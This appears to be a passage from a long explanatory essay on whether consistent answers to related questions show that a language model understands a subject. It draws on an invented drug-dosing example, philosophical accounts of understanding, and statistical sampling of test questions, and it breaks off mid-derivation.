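# Can consistency across related questions show whether a model understands?

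## What is being inferred from consistent answers

Consistency testing examines a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, by asking it a set of related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. A model can answer one question correctly and then get a closely related one wrong, so researchers learn little from a single right answer. When all the answers fit together, many people conclude that the model understands the subject. Understanding here means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another, rather than just having separate true answers. People who believe a model understands something are more willing to leave work to it.

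That reasoning contains three inferences, which people often treat as one even though each needs its own evidence. The first is from the answers a model has given to the answers it would give to questions it hasn't been asked. The second is from this wider competence to understanding. The third is from understanding to grounds for delegation, which means giving the model a task and relying on the result without redoing the work.

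### Language models and how people test them

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Developers train it rather than writing out rules for it to follow. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and adjust the strengths of the connections between the units until the network predicts well how pieces of text continue. This text, called the training data, comes from across the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a second stage of training, in which developers refine the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check as correct. The result is a very large set of numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers whether the model holds a particular rule, in the way a programmer can look up a line of ordinary code,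 so most of what people know about a model's abilities comes from its answers.

A prompt is the input that a user gives the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring key, used to compare models, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This often helps, as in a riddle about coffee beans that Bengio and colleagues describe. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a model that first tried out a pencil, coffee beans and a candle chose the right one. The model generates these steps as text, so a tester can examine them as further answers, but they are not a direct record of the computation behind the result.

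### A drug and its dose

Take an invented drug that the kidneys remove from the blood. Kidney clearance measures how fast they work, in millilitres of blood plasma per minute, and a healthy adult has a clearance of roughly 100 mL/min. For this drug the correct daily dose is 2 mg for each mL/min of clearance:

dose in mg = 2 × clearance in mL/min

A patient at 100 mL/min therefore needs 200 mg a day, and a patient at 50 mL/min needs 100 mg. The textbook dose is 200 mg because it is meant for a patient with healthy kidneys. One model might have the rule, while another has only the textbook figure.

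| Question | Correct answer | Model with the rule | Model with the textbook figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the daily dose at 100 mL/min? | 200 mg | 200 mg | 200 mg |
| What is it at 50 mL/min? | 100 mg | 100 mg | 200 mg |
| What is it at 75 mL/min? | 150 mg | 150 mg | 200 mg |
| A patient's correct dose is 120 mg. What is the clearance? | 60 mL/min | 60 mL/min | 100 mL/min |
| If clearance falls, what should happen to the dose? | It should fall | It should fall | It should stay the same |
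| One patient has a clearance of 90, another of 30. How do their doses compare? | The first needs three times as much | The first needs three times as much | Both need 200 mg |

Nobody could tell the two apart by their answers to the first question, and a benchmark that asked only about healthy patients would give both full marks. The later questions separate them because each one changes a condition, applies the rule in reverse, or compares two cases.

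A real model in the second position would probably give less consistent answers. Medical writing often advises cutting doses when the kidneys fail, so the model might well say that the dose should fall with clearance, but still recommend 200 mg for both the patient at 100 and the patient at 50. A tester who had never heard of the drug could spot the contradiction. Much of the appeal of consistency testing is that it can expose a fault without an answer key.

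### Consistency without accuracy

Consistency is agreement among a model's answers to questions whose correct answers constrain one another. Consistent answers can differ. The model with the rule is consistent when it answers 200 mg to one question and 100 mg to the next, because the rule requires different answers.

Consistent answers can also be false. Suppose a third model has learned a dose of 3 mg for each mL/min of clearance, which is wrong. It gives 300 mg at a clearance of 100 and 150 mg at 50, and it infers a clearance of 40 from a dose of 120 mg. These answers are all wrong but consistent with each other. The model with the textbook figure is also consistent if it always applies that figure, since all its answers then agree with the false belief that the dose never changes.

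High accuracy can hide disagreement. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 60% in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions in each. On a test of 100 questions, such a model would fail 40 in one language and a different 40 in the other, so its answers would agree on only 20. The paper also notes the opposite case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in both languages, so consistency is at its highest and accuracy is zero.

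In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how often GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 give consistent wrong answers to finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They took 200 questions from each of four sets and altered them in up to ten ways, including rewording, translation and shuffling the answer options, with three variants of each kind. They then scored how far the answers agreed across versions, from 0 to 1, and counted 0.8 or more as high consistency. Of 23,170 observations, 84.5% were consistent and correct, 5.2% were consistent and wrong, 6.8% were inconsistent and correct, and 3.5% were inconsistent and wrong.

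About 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the others, so consistency was some evidence of correctness. But most answers were highly consistent, so that group still contained 60% of all the errors. Keeping only these answers would have cut the error rate by about a third. In more than three quarters of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so asking again in another wording would be unlikely to help.

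In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), smaller models that were more consistent across paraphrases tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). The suggested explanation is that a simple model may repeat one answer however the question is worded. The most accurate models were also among the most consistent, so the relation depends on the strength of the model.

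Most of the alterations in these studies don't change the correct answer, so they are a weak test of understanding. The model with only the textbook figure would pass however many times a tester reworded the question about 100 mL/min, but it would fail as soon as the tester changed the clearance.

### From the questions asked to the rest

The first inference is partly ordinary statistics. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. One model can therefore have a statistically solid lead over another on a benchmark without enough evidence that it leads across the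 wider population.

An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed across questions and repeated attempts. In NIST's analysis, a group of models scored about 83% on both word problems about small tables and a task that involved judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more from question to question. So despite the similar averages, knowing which question comes next helps more in predicting whether a model will answer correctly on the table task, where chance has less effect on each attempt.

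Statistics of this kind apply only to questions drawn in the same way. Five hundred correct answers about patients with healthy kidneys are good evidence about the next such patient, but almost no evidence about a patient whose kidney function is 50 mL/min. Anyone claiming that a model is competent therefore needs to specify the full set of questions the claim is meant to cover and how often each one arises.

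People make this inference all the time when they judge one another. A student who defines a haiku correctly gets credit for knowing what a haiku is without being tested on every poem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, systematic ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, so an examiner can choose questions that catch the mistake. In the drug example, a nurse who gives the right dose at 100 and at 50 probably either knows the rule or has learned to halve the dose in kidney disease, and a question about 75 would settle which. No one has a comparable list of likely mistakes for models. A model might be right at 100, 50 and 75 and wrong at 73. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude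 that a test built for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

Users still seem to judge models the way they judge people. In surveys for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), participants explained how a model's answer to one question had changed their expectations about another. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". That would be a reasonable inference about a colleague who is good at mathematics, but whether it holds for a model has to be tested.

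### From competence to understanding

If a model answers correctly across the whole scope, whether that shows understanding depends on what the test measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies a term from psychology to language models, construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Construct validity is hardest to establish for abstract abilities such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that inferring understanding from correct answers is also rather new in machine learning. When a program classified X-rays well, people concluded that it classified X-rays of that sort well, not that it understood vision.

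*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a well-known case in which BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a benchmark that involved picking the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the questions so that these cues no longer worked, BERT did about as well as random guessing. The first inference failed here, since BERT lacked even the competence to answer slightly different questions. The case is therefore at least as much about that inference as about understanding, which people usually use it to illustrate.

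Even when a model's competence is real, it may not amount to understanding. A large enough table of stored answers would respond correctly to every question in it, and few people would say that it understood anything. But several philosophers treat the ability to say how things would differ under other conditions as central to understanding, and on that view broad competence of the right kind counts heavily toward understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call a model's statistical correlations "spurious" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

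A model may also get a question wrong even though it has the capacity to answer it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child may fail a reasoning test because the wording confused her. Likewise, a model that has the dosing rule may give the wrong dose when a prompt asks for it in grams, and a tester who saw only that answer would underrate the model.

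Van Duijn and colleagues describe the field as "deeply divided" over whether language models understand. They interpret the evidence to mean that training on text gives models a conceptual structure that mirrors parts of the world, but that the models' use of it remains sensitive to how common particular strings of words are. They add that the dispute is partly about words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is premature to dismiss understanding in models, and that critics are wrong to treat cognition as something a system either has at the human level or lacks altogether. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey in which researchers were already split. Of the 480 language-processing researchers surveyed, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The question was about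 what is possible in principle, so those who agreed did not necessarily think that any model of the time understood language.

### From understanding to delegation

A model that has the dosing rule could still be a bad choice for setting doses. It might take the clearance from the wrong patient's record, or work out the right dose and then enter another. Van Duijn and colleagues call the second failure the knowing-doing gap, in which what models state in text sometimes fits poorly with what they do as agents carrying out tasks with software tools. Bengio and colleagues report a broader "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in tests before release and less well under real conditions. Consistent answers don't rule out these failures. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) even found that the models that agreed more with their own earlier outputs also repeated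 more of the clinical mistakes physicians had identified.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegating to an AI system as a choice under uncertainty that depends on the system's values as well as the quality of its beliefs. In its analysis, willingness to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment of values. Delegating a particular type of problem requires much less alignment, and can be rational with a moderately misaligned system if its better information or wider reach brings enough gain.

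Delegation can also be reasonable when the model has no understanding at all. If a clinic has measured every patient's clearance and found it to be 100 mL/min, the model with only the textbook figure gives the right dose each time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term trust calibration for matching trust in a system to what it can actually do. The paper adds that where mistakes are grave, close monitoring may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. Whether the clinic should rely on the model depends on how often it will see a patient with failing kidneys, and whether anyone would notice the wrong dose before the patient took it.

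## Accounts of understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

Anyone testing whether a model understands the dosing rule first has to decide which answers would count as a pass. Philosophers disagree about this even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces the subject to Plato, who thought that a person with real understanding had a systematic grasp of things and not just a stock of truths. Many recent accounts treat understanding as an ability, and the one they mention most often is answering what-if questions, which ask how an outcome would change if a condition changed. Philosophers call these w-questions, after "what if things had been different".

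### Knowing a cause without understanding it

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm retells a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find their house burned down, and the fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes the chief, who is reliable, so he seems to know why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he doesn't understand why it happened.

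Alison Hills gives a moral version. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone believes this because a trustworthy authority told her. When a friend asks about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions, she cannot answer. Hills says this person may know why eating meat is wrong without understanding why.

Grimm replies that people can know a cause in two ways, and compares this with arithmetic. Someone can accept on trust that 207 + 86 = 293, and even that the sum must be 293, without seeing why. Grimm thinks the boy similarly accepts a true sentence about the cause without seeing how the fire depended on the wiring. Someone who did see this would know the cause and also understand the fire. So Grimm keeps the traditional view that understanding is knowledge of causes, but agrees with Pritchard and Hills that accepting the right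 sentence isn't enough.

A language model can easily be in the boy's position. Its training text may state many times that patients with failing kidneys need less of a drug "because the kidneys remove it", and the model can repeat this explanation whenever someone asks. On any of these views, repeating it is weak evidence of understanding.

### What the ability consists in

Much of this work starts from a theory of explanation that James Woodward published in 2003. On this theory, one thing explains another when changing the first would change the second in a predictable way. Siegel's *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* quotes Woodward's claim that explanations provide understanding "by exhibiting a pattern of counter-factual dependence" between what explains and what is explained. In the drug example, clearance helps to explain the level of the drug in a patient's blood,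 because the level would fall if her kidneys recovered. The colour of the tablet doesn't explain the level, because dyeing the tablet wouldn't change it.

In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski argue that understanding something is simply the ability to make correct what-if inferences about it. Someone who understands can tell what would have happened in other circumstances, what would happen if something changed now, and how to bring about a result they want. Confident but mistaken answers don't count. They allow that a person may need a mental model to make these inferences, but they don't equate understanding with the model, because people judge whether a mental model is correct by the answers it leads to.

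*Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm, 2015) gives the mind a larger role. Grimm describes someone in a coffee shop who knocks a table with her knee and spills a cup. An onlooker could represent the scene as a map of variables, such as the position of the knee, the time of day, the music and the colour of the cup, with an arrow from the knee to the spill. Accepting such a map because an expert vouched for it wouldn't give the onlooker understanding. To understand the spill, she has to be able to change a variable in thought and anticipate which of the others would change with it. Grimm calls maps that can be used this way "mobile".

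Part of this ability is knowing what would stay the same. For example, the coffee would have spilled even if the music had stopped. A tester who followed Grimm would therefore ask some questions about changes that make no difference, such as what happens to the dose if the patient takes it from a blue cup. A model that had only learned to alter its answer whenever a question mentioned a change would get these wrong.

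According to Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016), a person who understands why something is true has the relation between that fact and its reason under her control. She can explain the fact, explain similar cases, and draw the right conclusion when she learns that the reason holds. Hills's examples are often moral, like the duty to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, so the same abilities apply to questions that aren't about causes. On this account, the question about fish is a fair test because it requires applying a reason to a new case.

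In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp divides the field into "explanationists", who think that knowing explanations is the key to understanding, and "manipulationists", who think that understanding involves being able to manipulate certain representations. Kelp sides with neither and proposes that the fullest understanding of something is fully comprehensive and well-connected knowledge of it. Daniel Wilkenfeld, a manipulationist, holds that a person who understands something has a mental representation of it that she can alter to draw new inferences. On his view, a correct answer about a new patient is evidence that the person has such a representation, whereas Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that being able to give such answers is the understanding itself.

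### Recognising instances

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, proposes a narrower ability. Strevens imagines a biology student learning about "effective population". Biologists often assume that the animals in a group mate at random, which leads to errors when the animals actually mate with their neighbours. Biologists can correct for these errors by replacing the real population with a smaller number, called the effective population. The student has memorised the formulas for this number and when to use each, and she gets ordinary exam questions right, but she has no idea why anyone would use a number other than the real population.

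Strevens argues that she lacks the ability to work out the effective population in the countless cases that her formulas don't cover. On this account, grasping a property means being able to recognise its instances, including imagined ones. A person grasps a property better if she recognises its instances more reliably and can recognise a wider variety of them. Understanding why something happens then means grasping the parts of a correct explanation and how they fit together.

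For Strevens, whether a person grasps a property doesn't depend on what she can do with it once she has recognised it. A child who has just learned what a prime number is can check whether 41 is prime, but can't prove anything interesting about primes. Strevens credits the child with a firm grasp of the property, but accepts that there is much more to understand about primes and treats grasp as only a first step. On Hills's account, the ability to draw further conclusions matters too.

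A tester following Strevens might describe twenty patients with too much of the drug in their blood and ask which of them have too much because their kidneys clear it slowly. A model could do well at this and still be unable to calculate a dose. The biology student also shows why the cases should be unfamiliar, since she would do well on the ones in the textbook.

### Three levels of question

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) come closest to designing an actual test, in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They propose judging people and machines in the same way, by what they can do. In their framework, how well someone understands a phenomenon depends on whether she has enough information about it, can explain it, and can draw a broad range of correct inferences about changed conditions. The three criteria correspond to what-questions, why-questions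 and what-if questions.

To write such questions for the drug, we need to know why the dosing rule works. The more slowly the kidneys remove a drug, the more of it builds up, so with regular doses the average level in the blood is proportional to

dose ÷ clearance

A patient on 200 mg with a clearance of 100 mL/min has a dose-to-clearance ratio of 2. If her clearance fell to 50 and she stayed on 200 mg, the ratio would be 4, and she would have twice the intended drug level in her blood. Cutting the dose to 100 mg would bring the ratio back to 2. The rule of 2 mg for each mL/min keeps this ratio constant.

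A what-question is "Which organ removes the drug?", and the answer is the kidneys. A why-question is "Why does a patient at 50 mL/min need 100 mg rather than 200?" A good answer is that her kidneys remove the drug half as fast, so the usual dose would build up to twice the intended level. A what-if question is "What would happen if a patient's clearance fell from 100 to 40 and her dose stayed at 200 mg?" The ratio of dose to clearance would rise from 2 to 5, so the drug level would settle at two and a half times its original value.

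Barman and colleagues distinguish what-if questions that change a variable already in the explanation from those that introduce something outside it. In their example of a weight on a spring, a tester can ask what happens if the spring is stiffer or if it breaks. In the drug example, suppose a patient with a kidney clearance of 50 mL/min starts another treatment that makes her liver remove the drug at a further 100 mL/min. Her total clearance is now 150 mL/min, so she needs 2 × 150 = 300 mg. A model that had only the formula based on kidney clearance would answer 100 mg. Although it would have answered every question in the previous section correctly, this mistake would show that it had the formula without the reason for it.

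Barman and colleagues argue that what-if questions alone are not enough, because a model that could answer only some of the easier questions would then count as having no understanding, and nobody could measure how close it was to having more. They also say that anyone who can answer what-if questions should be able to answer why-questions too, which seems doubtful. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, points out that people can often predict how a thing will behave, or handle it successfully, without being able to put what they know into words. For example, an experienced nurse might give every patient the right dose but explain it badly. It is therefore safer to score each level of question separately than to infer one score from another.

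Henk de Regt, one of the four philosophers and scientists behind this framework, has since expressed doubts about judging understanding only by what a system can do. "I'm still hesitant to say that it's real understanding," he said in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025). In his earlier account, a scientist understands a phenomenon by explaining it with a theory that is intelligible to her. He thinks the behavioural approach gives up this intelligibility requirement, which he calls "quite crucial". He also developed that account by studying how human scientists work, and finds it difficult to say that computers could replace them in it.

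De Regt tests whether a theory is intelligible to a scientist by asking whether she can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A tester can apply this to a model, for instance by asking whether a patient's dose should rise or fall when her kidneys recover. But the test presupposes that the person has a theory, and de Regt is unsure whether machines do. He mentions a colleague's work on whether neural networks have stand-ins that function as concepts, and suggests that something similar might be true of theories. He also wonders whether it would be more useful to ask what scientists and machines can do together.

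### How much someone understands

Nearly all these philosophers agree that understanding comes in degrees. For Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, how much a person understands depends on how many correct what-if inferences she can make and how precise they are.

Siegel gives a counterexample, adapted from David Lewis. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation, and the candidate gets a job at Cornell, meets a partner there, and has children and later grandchildren. One account gives the steps from the letter to the job, the partner and the grandchildren. Another says that the letter caused the grandchildren to exist, and adds that Lewis wrote it because the candidate's dissertation impressed him, that it went by post, and that someone on the hiring committee admired Lewis's work. Siegel argues that both accounts answer the same number of what-if questions, but only the first makes clear how a letter could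 lead to grandchildren. He concludes that understanding also requires a distinctive mental state, the one we are in when we see how the events in a story bear on its ending.

The example is a good objection to counting, but the conclusion about a mental state doesn't follow so easily. From the first account, a reader can learn what would have happened if the candidate had taken the job and never met the partner. She can't learn that from the second, though she can learn what would have happened if the letter had got lost in the post. Someone who wants to know how the letter led to the grandchildren needs the first kind of answer. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that some inferences matter more than others, for theoretical or practical reasons. If so, a tester could give the important questions more weight and would not have to look for a mental state. But she would have to say which questions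 are important, which she couldn't learn from any score.

Wei's *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) develops a formal logic for such comparisons. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may understand the orbit by the standards of a classroom but not by those of a university seminar. Wei represents these standards as numbered levels, starting from a minimal explanation. Meeting a higher standard entails meeting all the lower ones, and ideal understanding means meeting every finite level. The logic does not specify what makes one standard higher than another.

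In practice, standards for understanding may be hard to rank in a single order. Strevens measures grasp by both reliability and variety, and a model can do better on one but worse on the other. For example, one model might be right 99% of the time about patients with healthy kidneys but very unreliable about the rest, while another is right 90% of the time about everyone. Neither simply understands more than the other. A clinic could still choose between them if it knew how many of its patients have failing kidneys.

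### Two senses of counterfactual competence

Counterfactual competence is the ability to say correctly how things would differ if conditions were different. People can easily confuse it with giving answers that would still have been right if the questions had been different, which is close to what philosophers of knowledge call tracking the truth. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain Emily Sullivan's view, someone who knows that a traffic light is red would also have got the colour right if it had been green.

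A system can track a quantity without being able to answer what-if questions about it, and the reverse is also possible. A thermometer tracks the temperature because it would have shown a lower figure on a colder day, but it can't answer a question about what would happen to the lake in a frost. Similarly, a dosing device that doubles whatever clearance a nurse enters tracks the correct dose because it would have been right for any patient she chose, but it can't answer a question about what would happen if the liver also removed the drug.

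By contrast, suppose a model has memorised one textbook sentence: "If clearance fell from 100 to 50 and the dose stayed the same, the level in the blood would double." It can correctly answer a what-if question about that change. But if asked about a fall from 100 to 40, it would still answer that the level would double, which is wrong.

A test can therefore give evidence of tracking or counterfactual competence without giving evidence of the other. Fifty questions about the dose at different clearances are good evidence of tracking but show little about counterfactual competence. A single what-if question tests one changed condition but doesn't show that the model would have handled a different one. Testers who want evidence of both need what-if questions that vary in what they change and by how much. Experiments that replace the rule of a familiar task are one way to get such questions.

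Sullivan uses the traffic light to argue that understanding needs no special abilities, because ordinary knowledge already requires a person to respond correctly to changes in the world. This seems right about knowledge, but it doesn't explain what the boy in the house fire case lacks. His belief tracks the cause quite well, because a reliable fire chief would have told him something else if the cause had been different, but he still couldn't say whether the house would have burned with the power switched off.

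Kareem Khalifa has a better answer to this difficulty. He agrees that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists use the same ones whenever they test explanations and rule out bad ones. The boy hasn't ruled anything out, so he lacks the knowledge Khalifa requires. Someone might object that these abilities are a means of gaining knowledge, whereas understanding requires ending up with an ability one can use again. But it is hard to imagine someone who can rule out rival explanations of the drug's behaviour and yet can't say what would happen if a patient's kidneys failed.

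The dispute matters less for testing than for the theory of knowledge. If Khalifa is right, what-if questions are still useful as evidence that someone knows a correct explanation. A tester would also want to ask why other explanations fail. She might ask how we know that the kidneys, not the liver, remove the drug. A good answer would be that the drug builds up in patients with failing kidneys and healthy livers.

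### Whether it matters where the understanding came from

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding depends on how a person or model came by its answers, a history that a tester can't change by varying the questions.

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that luck matters much less for understanding than for knowledge. In one of his examples, someone reads a history book full of errors about the Comanche, and his dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the history. Besides accuracy, Kvanvig requires that a person grasp how the pieces of information are related and hold a view that fits the evidence they have.

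Pritchard and Grimm find this implausible. Grimm imagines someone who has been fooled into trusting animal entrails as a guide to the world and who, by a one-in-a-million chance, reads a true explanation from them. If Kvanvig were right, this person could understand the thing explained. Pritchard and Grimm think understanding requires a grasp that comes from a reliable source or method. Grimm notes that Kvanvig later considered adding such a condition and regarded it as a minor revision, though Grimm considers it a major one.

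Pritchard and Hills do allow one sort of luck. Suppose many sources give plausible but false accounts of the house fire, and someone happens to rely on the only one that has it right. They say she can understand why the house burned down, even though this luck prevents her from knowing why. Strevens goes further and sides with Kvanvig. He thinks that knowledge requires a belief to be secure, that grasp requires a kind of direct familiarity with the thing, and that a belief can have one without the other, though he says he doesn't defend this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that studies of how people judge such cases give mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck.

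Suppose that a model learned the dosing rule from a website whose author made up the figure of 2 mg, which happened to be correct. The model will answer every question about the drug correctly. Kvanvig's 2003 account wouldn't count the lucky origin against the model's understanding, while Pritchard's would. More questions about this drug couldn't settle the disagreement, because the model would give the same answers if it had learned the figure from a reliable source. Questions about other drugs on the website probably would expose the unreliable source, since made-up figures are seldom right. So a clinic that uses the model for many drugs has a practical reason to care where its answers come from, whichever account of understanding is right.

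### Simulators, illusions and slips

A harder case for the ability view is someone who answers by running a simulator. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski discuss the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents of two kinds live on a checkerboard, and any agent with too few neighbours of its own kind moves to a random empty square. Even without any preference for segregation, if agents move only when less than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind, the first moves leave other agents below that threshold. Those agents move in turn, and the board ends up highly segregated.

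Few people could work this out in their heads, let alone say what would happen with different preferences or larger neighbourhoods, but with a simulation they can. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the understanding then belongs to the researcher and the simulation together, because together they make the correct inferences.

Many people will object that someone who types numbers into a program and reads out the results needn't understand anything. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can accept much of this, because they distinguish understanding a simulation from understanding the world with its help. Someone who understands the simulation knows how its results depend on its assumptions, can adapt it to a new situation, and can judge which of its parts matter most for applying it to the world. They also suggest measuring what the simulation contributes by comparing the correct what-if inferences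 people can make with and without it. For example, a nurse who relies on dosing software might make hundreds of these inferences with it and three without it.

Strevens instead lets scientific instruments count toward a person's grasp, but not help from other agents, so a student who has to ask her teacher where the forces are gets no credit. It isn't obvious whether a language model consulted by a doctor would count as an instrument or an agent. The ability view does require testers to say exactly who or what took the test. If a language model passed with a calculator, the result applies to the two together, and a clinic that runs the model without the calculator can't rely on it. Some philosophers would add that how the answers are produced also matters, as in Ned Block's example of a machine that looks up every reply in a vast table.

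Simulators can also make people think they understand more than they do. Ylikoski separates understanding from the sense of understanding, the feeling that one understands, and reports experiments by Frank Keil and colleagues that show how much the two can differ. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood various devices and systems. They then wrote detailed explanations of how some of them worked and rated their original understanding again. They gave another rating after answering questions that experts consider central, and a final one after reading an expert's explanation.

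The ratings dropped sharply from one step to the next, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately, so this wasn't just general overconfidence. Keil suggests several causes. For example, people may mistake what they can see in the object for something they remember, or confuse knowing what a car's brakes do with knowing how they work. People also rarely have to give explanations, so they seldom find out that they can't.

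Ylikoski argues that scientists are likely to suffer from the same illusion, though he offers this as a hypothesis. Because the experiments were on people, they don't show that language models overrate themselves in the same way, but they do show that people's own feeling of understanding is poor evidence that they understand. A doctor who reads a model's fluent explanation and feels that she now understands the drug should check by trying to answer some what-if questions herself.

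The ability view also has to allow for slips, as when a pharmacist who knows how a drug works types 1,000 mg but means 100. Ylikoski describes understanding as a lasting attribute of a person, not a moment or an experience, and a lasting ability can survive an occasional failure. But if we excused every wrong answer as a slip, no test could show that someone lacks understanding.

The pattern of errors helps to tell slips from misunderstanding. If the pharmacist slipped, she will probably get the same question right the next day, and she will recognise the mistake when someone points it out. Her errors will also be scattered, whereas the model with only the textbook figure will be wrong every time about patients whose clearance isn't 100, and only about them. A tester can check for this by repeating questions and comparing errors across kinds of case. Even if slips don't count against understanding,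 a clinic has to count them, because a tenfold overdose is just as dangerous when it results from a slip.

The table lists what would count as a pass under each account, and what a perfect score on a test of the drug would leave undecided.

| Account | What would count as a pass | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Woodward | An explanation that shows how the drug level depends on clearance | Whether the explanation would hold under changes nobody asked about |
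| Kuorikoski and Ylikoski | Precise, correct answers to a wide range of what-if questions, with or without a simulator | Whether the untested what-if questions would go as well |
| Grimm | Anticipating what a change would affect and what it would leave alone | Whether the grasp came from a reliable source |
| Hills | Explaining the dose, handling similar cases and drawing conclusions from the reason | Whether the control extends to cases less like the ones in the test |
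| Wilkenfeld | Adapting a mental representation of the drug to new cases | Whether there is such a representation behind the answers |
| Strevens | Recognising the relevant properties in familiar, unfamiliar and imagined cases, and how they fit together | Whether someone else supplied the answers |
| Barman and colleagues | A graded score on what-, why- and what-if questions | Where to set the threshold for enough understanding |
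| De Regt's own account | Explaining the dose with a theory that is intelligible to the one explaining | Whether a machine has a theory at all |
| Siegel | Seeing how each step in the explanation bears on the outcome | Whether the required mental state is present |
| Khalifa | Knowing a correct explanation and being able to rule out its rivals | Whether the knowledge came from weighing evidence or from repeating a source |
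| Kvanvig (2003) | An accurate grasp of how the facts connect, in line with one's evidence | Whether it fits the evidence the answerer has |
| Pritchard | An accurate grasp, including how the cause produces the effect, from a reliable source | Whether the source was reliable |

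## Choosing questions that stand for all the others

Even a single drug raises more questions than anyone can ask. If a tester changed the clearance one unit at a time from 10 to 120 mL/min, she would have 111 questions about the dose alone, before adding a second treatment, a damaged liver or a new wording. She has to ask some questions and draw conclusions about the rest, which she can justify in two well-developed ways. She can choose questions at random and use statistics to put an upper limit on how often the model could be failing on the others, or she can pick questions that nobody could answer correctly without understanding the drug. Random sampling works for any model but takes many questions. A handful of well-chosen questions may be enough, but only if the tester knows what kinds of mistakes the model could make.

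### Random questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding entirely by how well a person or machine answers questions. They follow the pragmatist philosophers' view that a concept means no more than its observable consequences, so they see nothing to gain from looking inside the model.

Their definition starts with a scope, which is a set of questions and the probability of each one coming up. They point out that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic or magnetism, and that a schoolchild's arithmetic is a different scope from a professional mathematician's. The probabilities can reflect how often each question arises in practice, or give more weight to questions that matter more. If a question is in the scope, its natural rewordings should be too.

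Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 counts as ridiculous. "I don't know" is also an answer, and would score badly for 1 + 1 and well for a famous unsolved problem. For the drug, a tester might give 1 for the right dose, 0.8 for a dose within 10% of it, 0.3 for "I don't know" and 0 for a dose that would harm the patient.

On this definition, a model understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

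average score over the scope ≥ passing grade

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ limit on ridiculous answers

The passing grade might be 0.7, while the limit on ridiculous answers should be tiny, such as 0.001. An average alone would miss some dangerous models. For example, a model that gives 99 patients in 100 the perfect dose and the other one a fatal dose has an average score of 0.99, but it far exceeds the limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't set the limit at zero, because no finite number of questions could show that a model never gives a ridiculous answer. They also note that we credit people with understanding despite very occasional lapses.

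One way to choose the limit is to imagine a future test. Suppose we want a 95% chance that the model will answer 100 questions without giving a ridiculous answer. If it gives ridiculous answers at a rate r, the chance that it gives none in 100 questions is (1 − r)^100. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives a limit of about 0.05%, or one answer in 2,000.

### How many questions it takes

To check whether a model meets this limit, a tester draws n questions independently from the scope. If the model gives ridiculous answers at a rate r, it has a (1 − r)^n chance of giving none. A long clean run is therefore evidence that r is small. For a bound at 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Writing δ for that 5%, we get

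(1 − r)^n = δ

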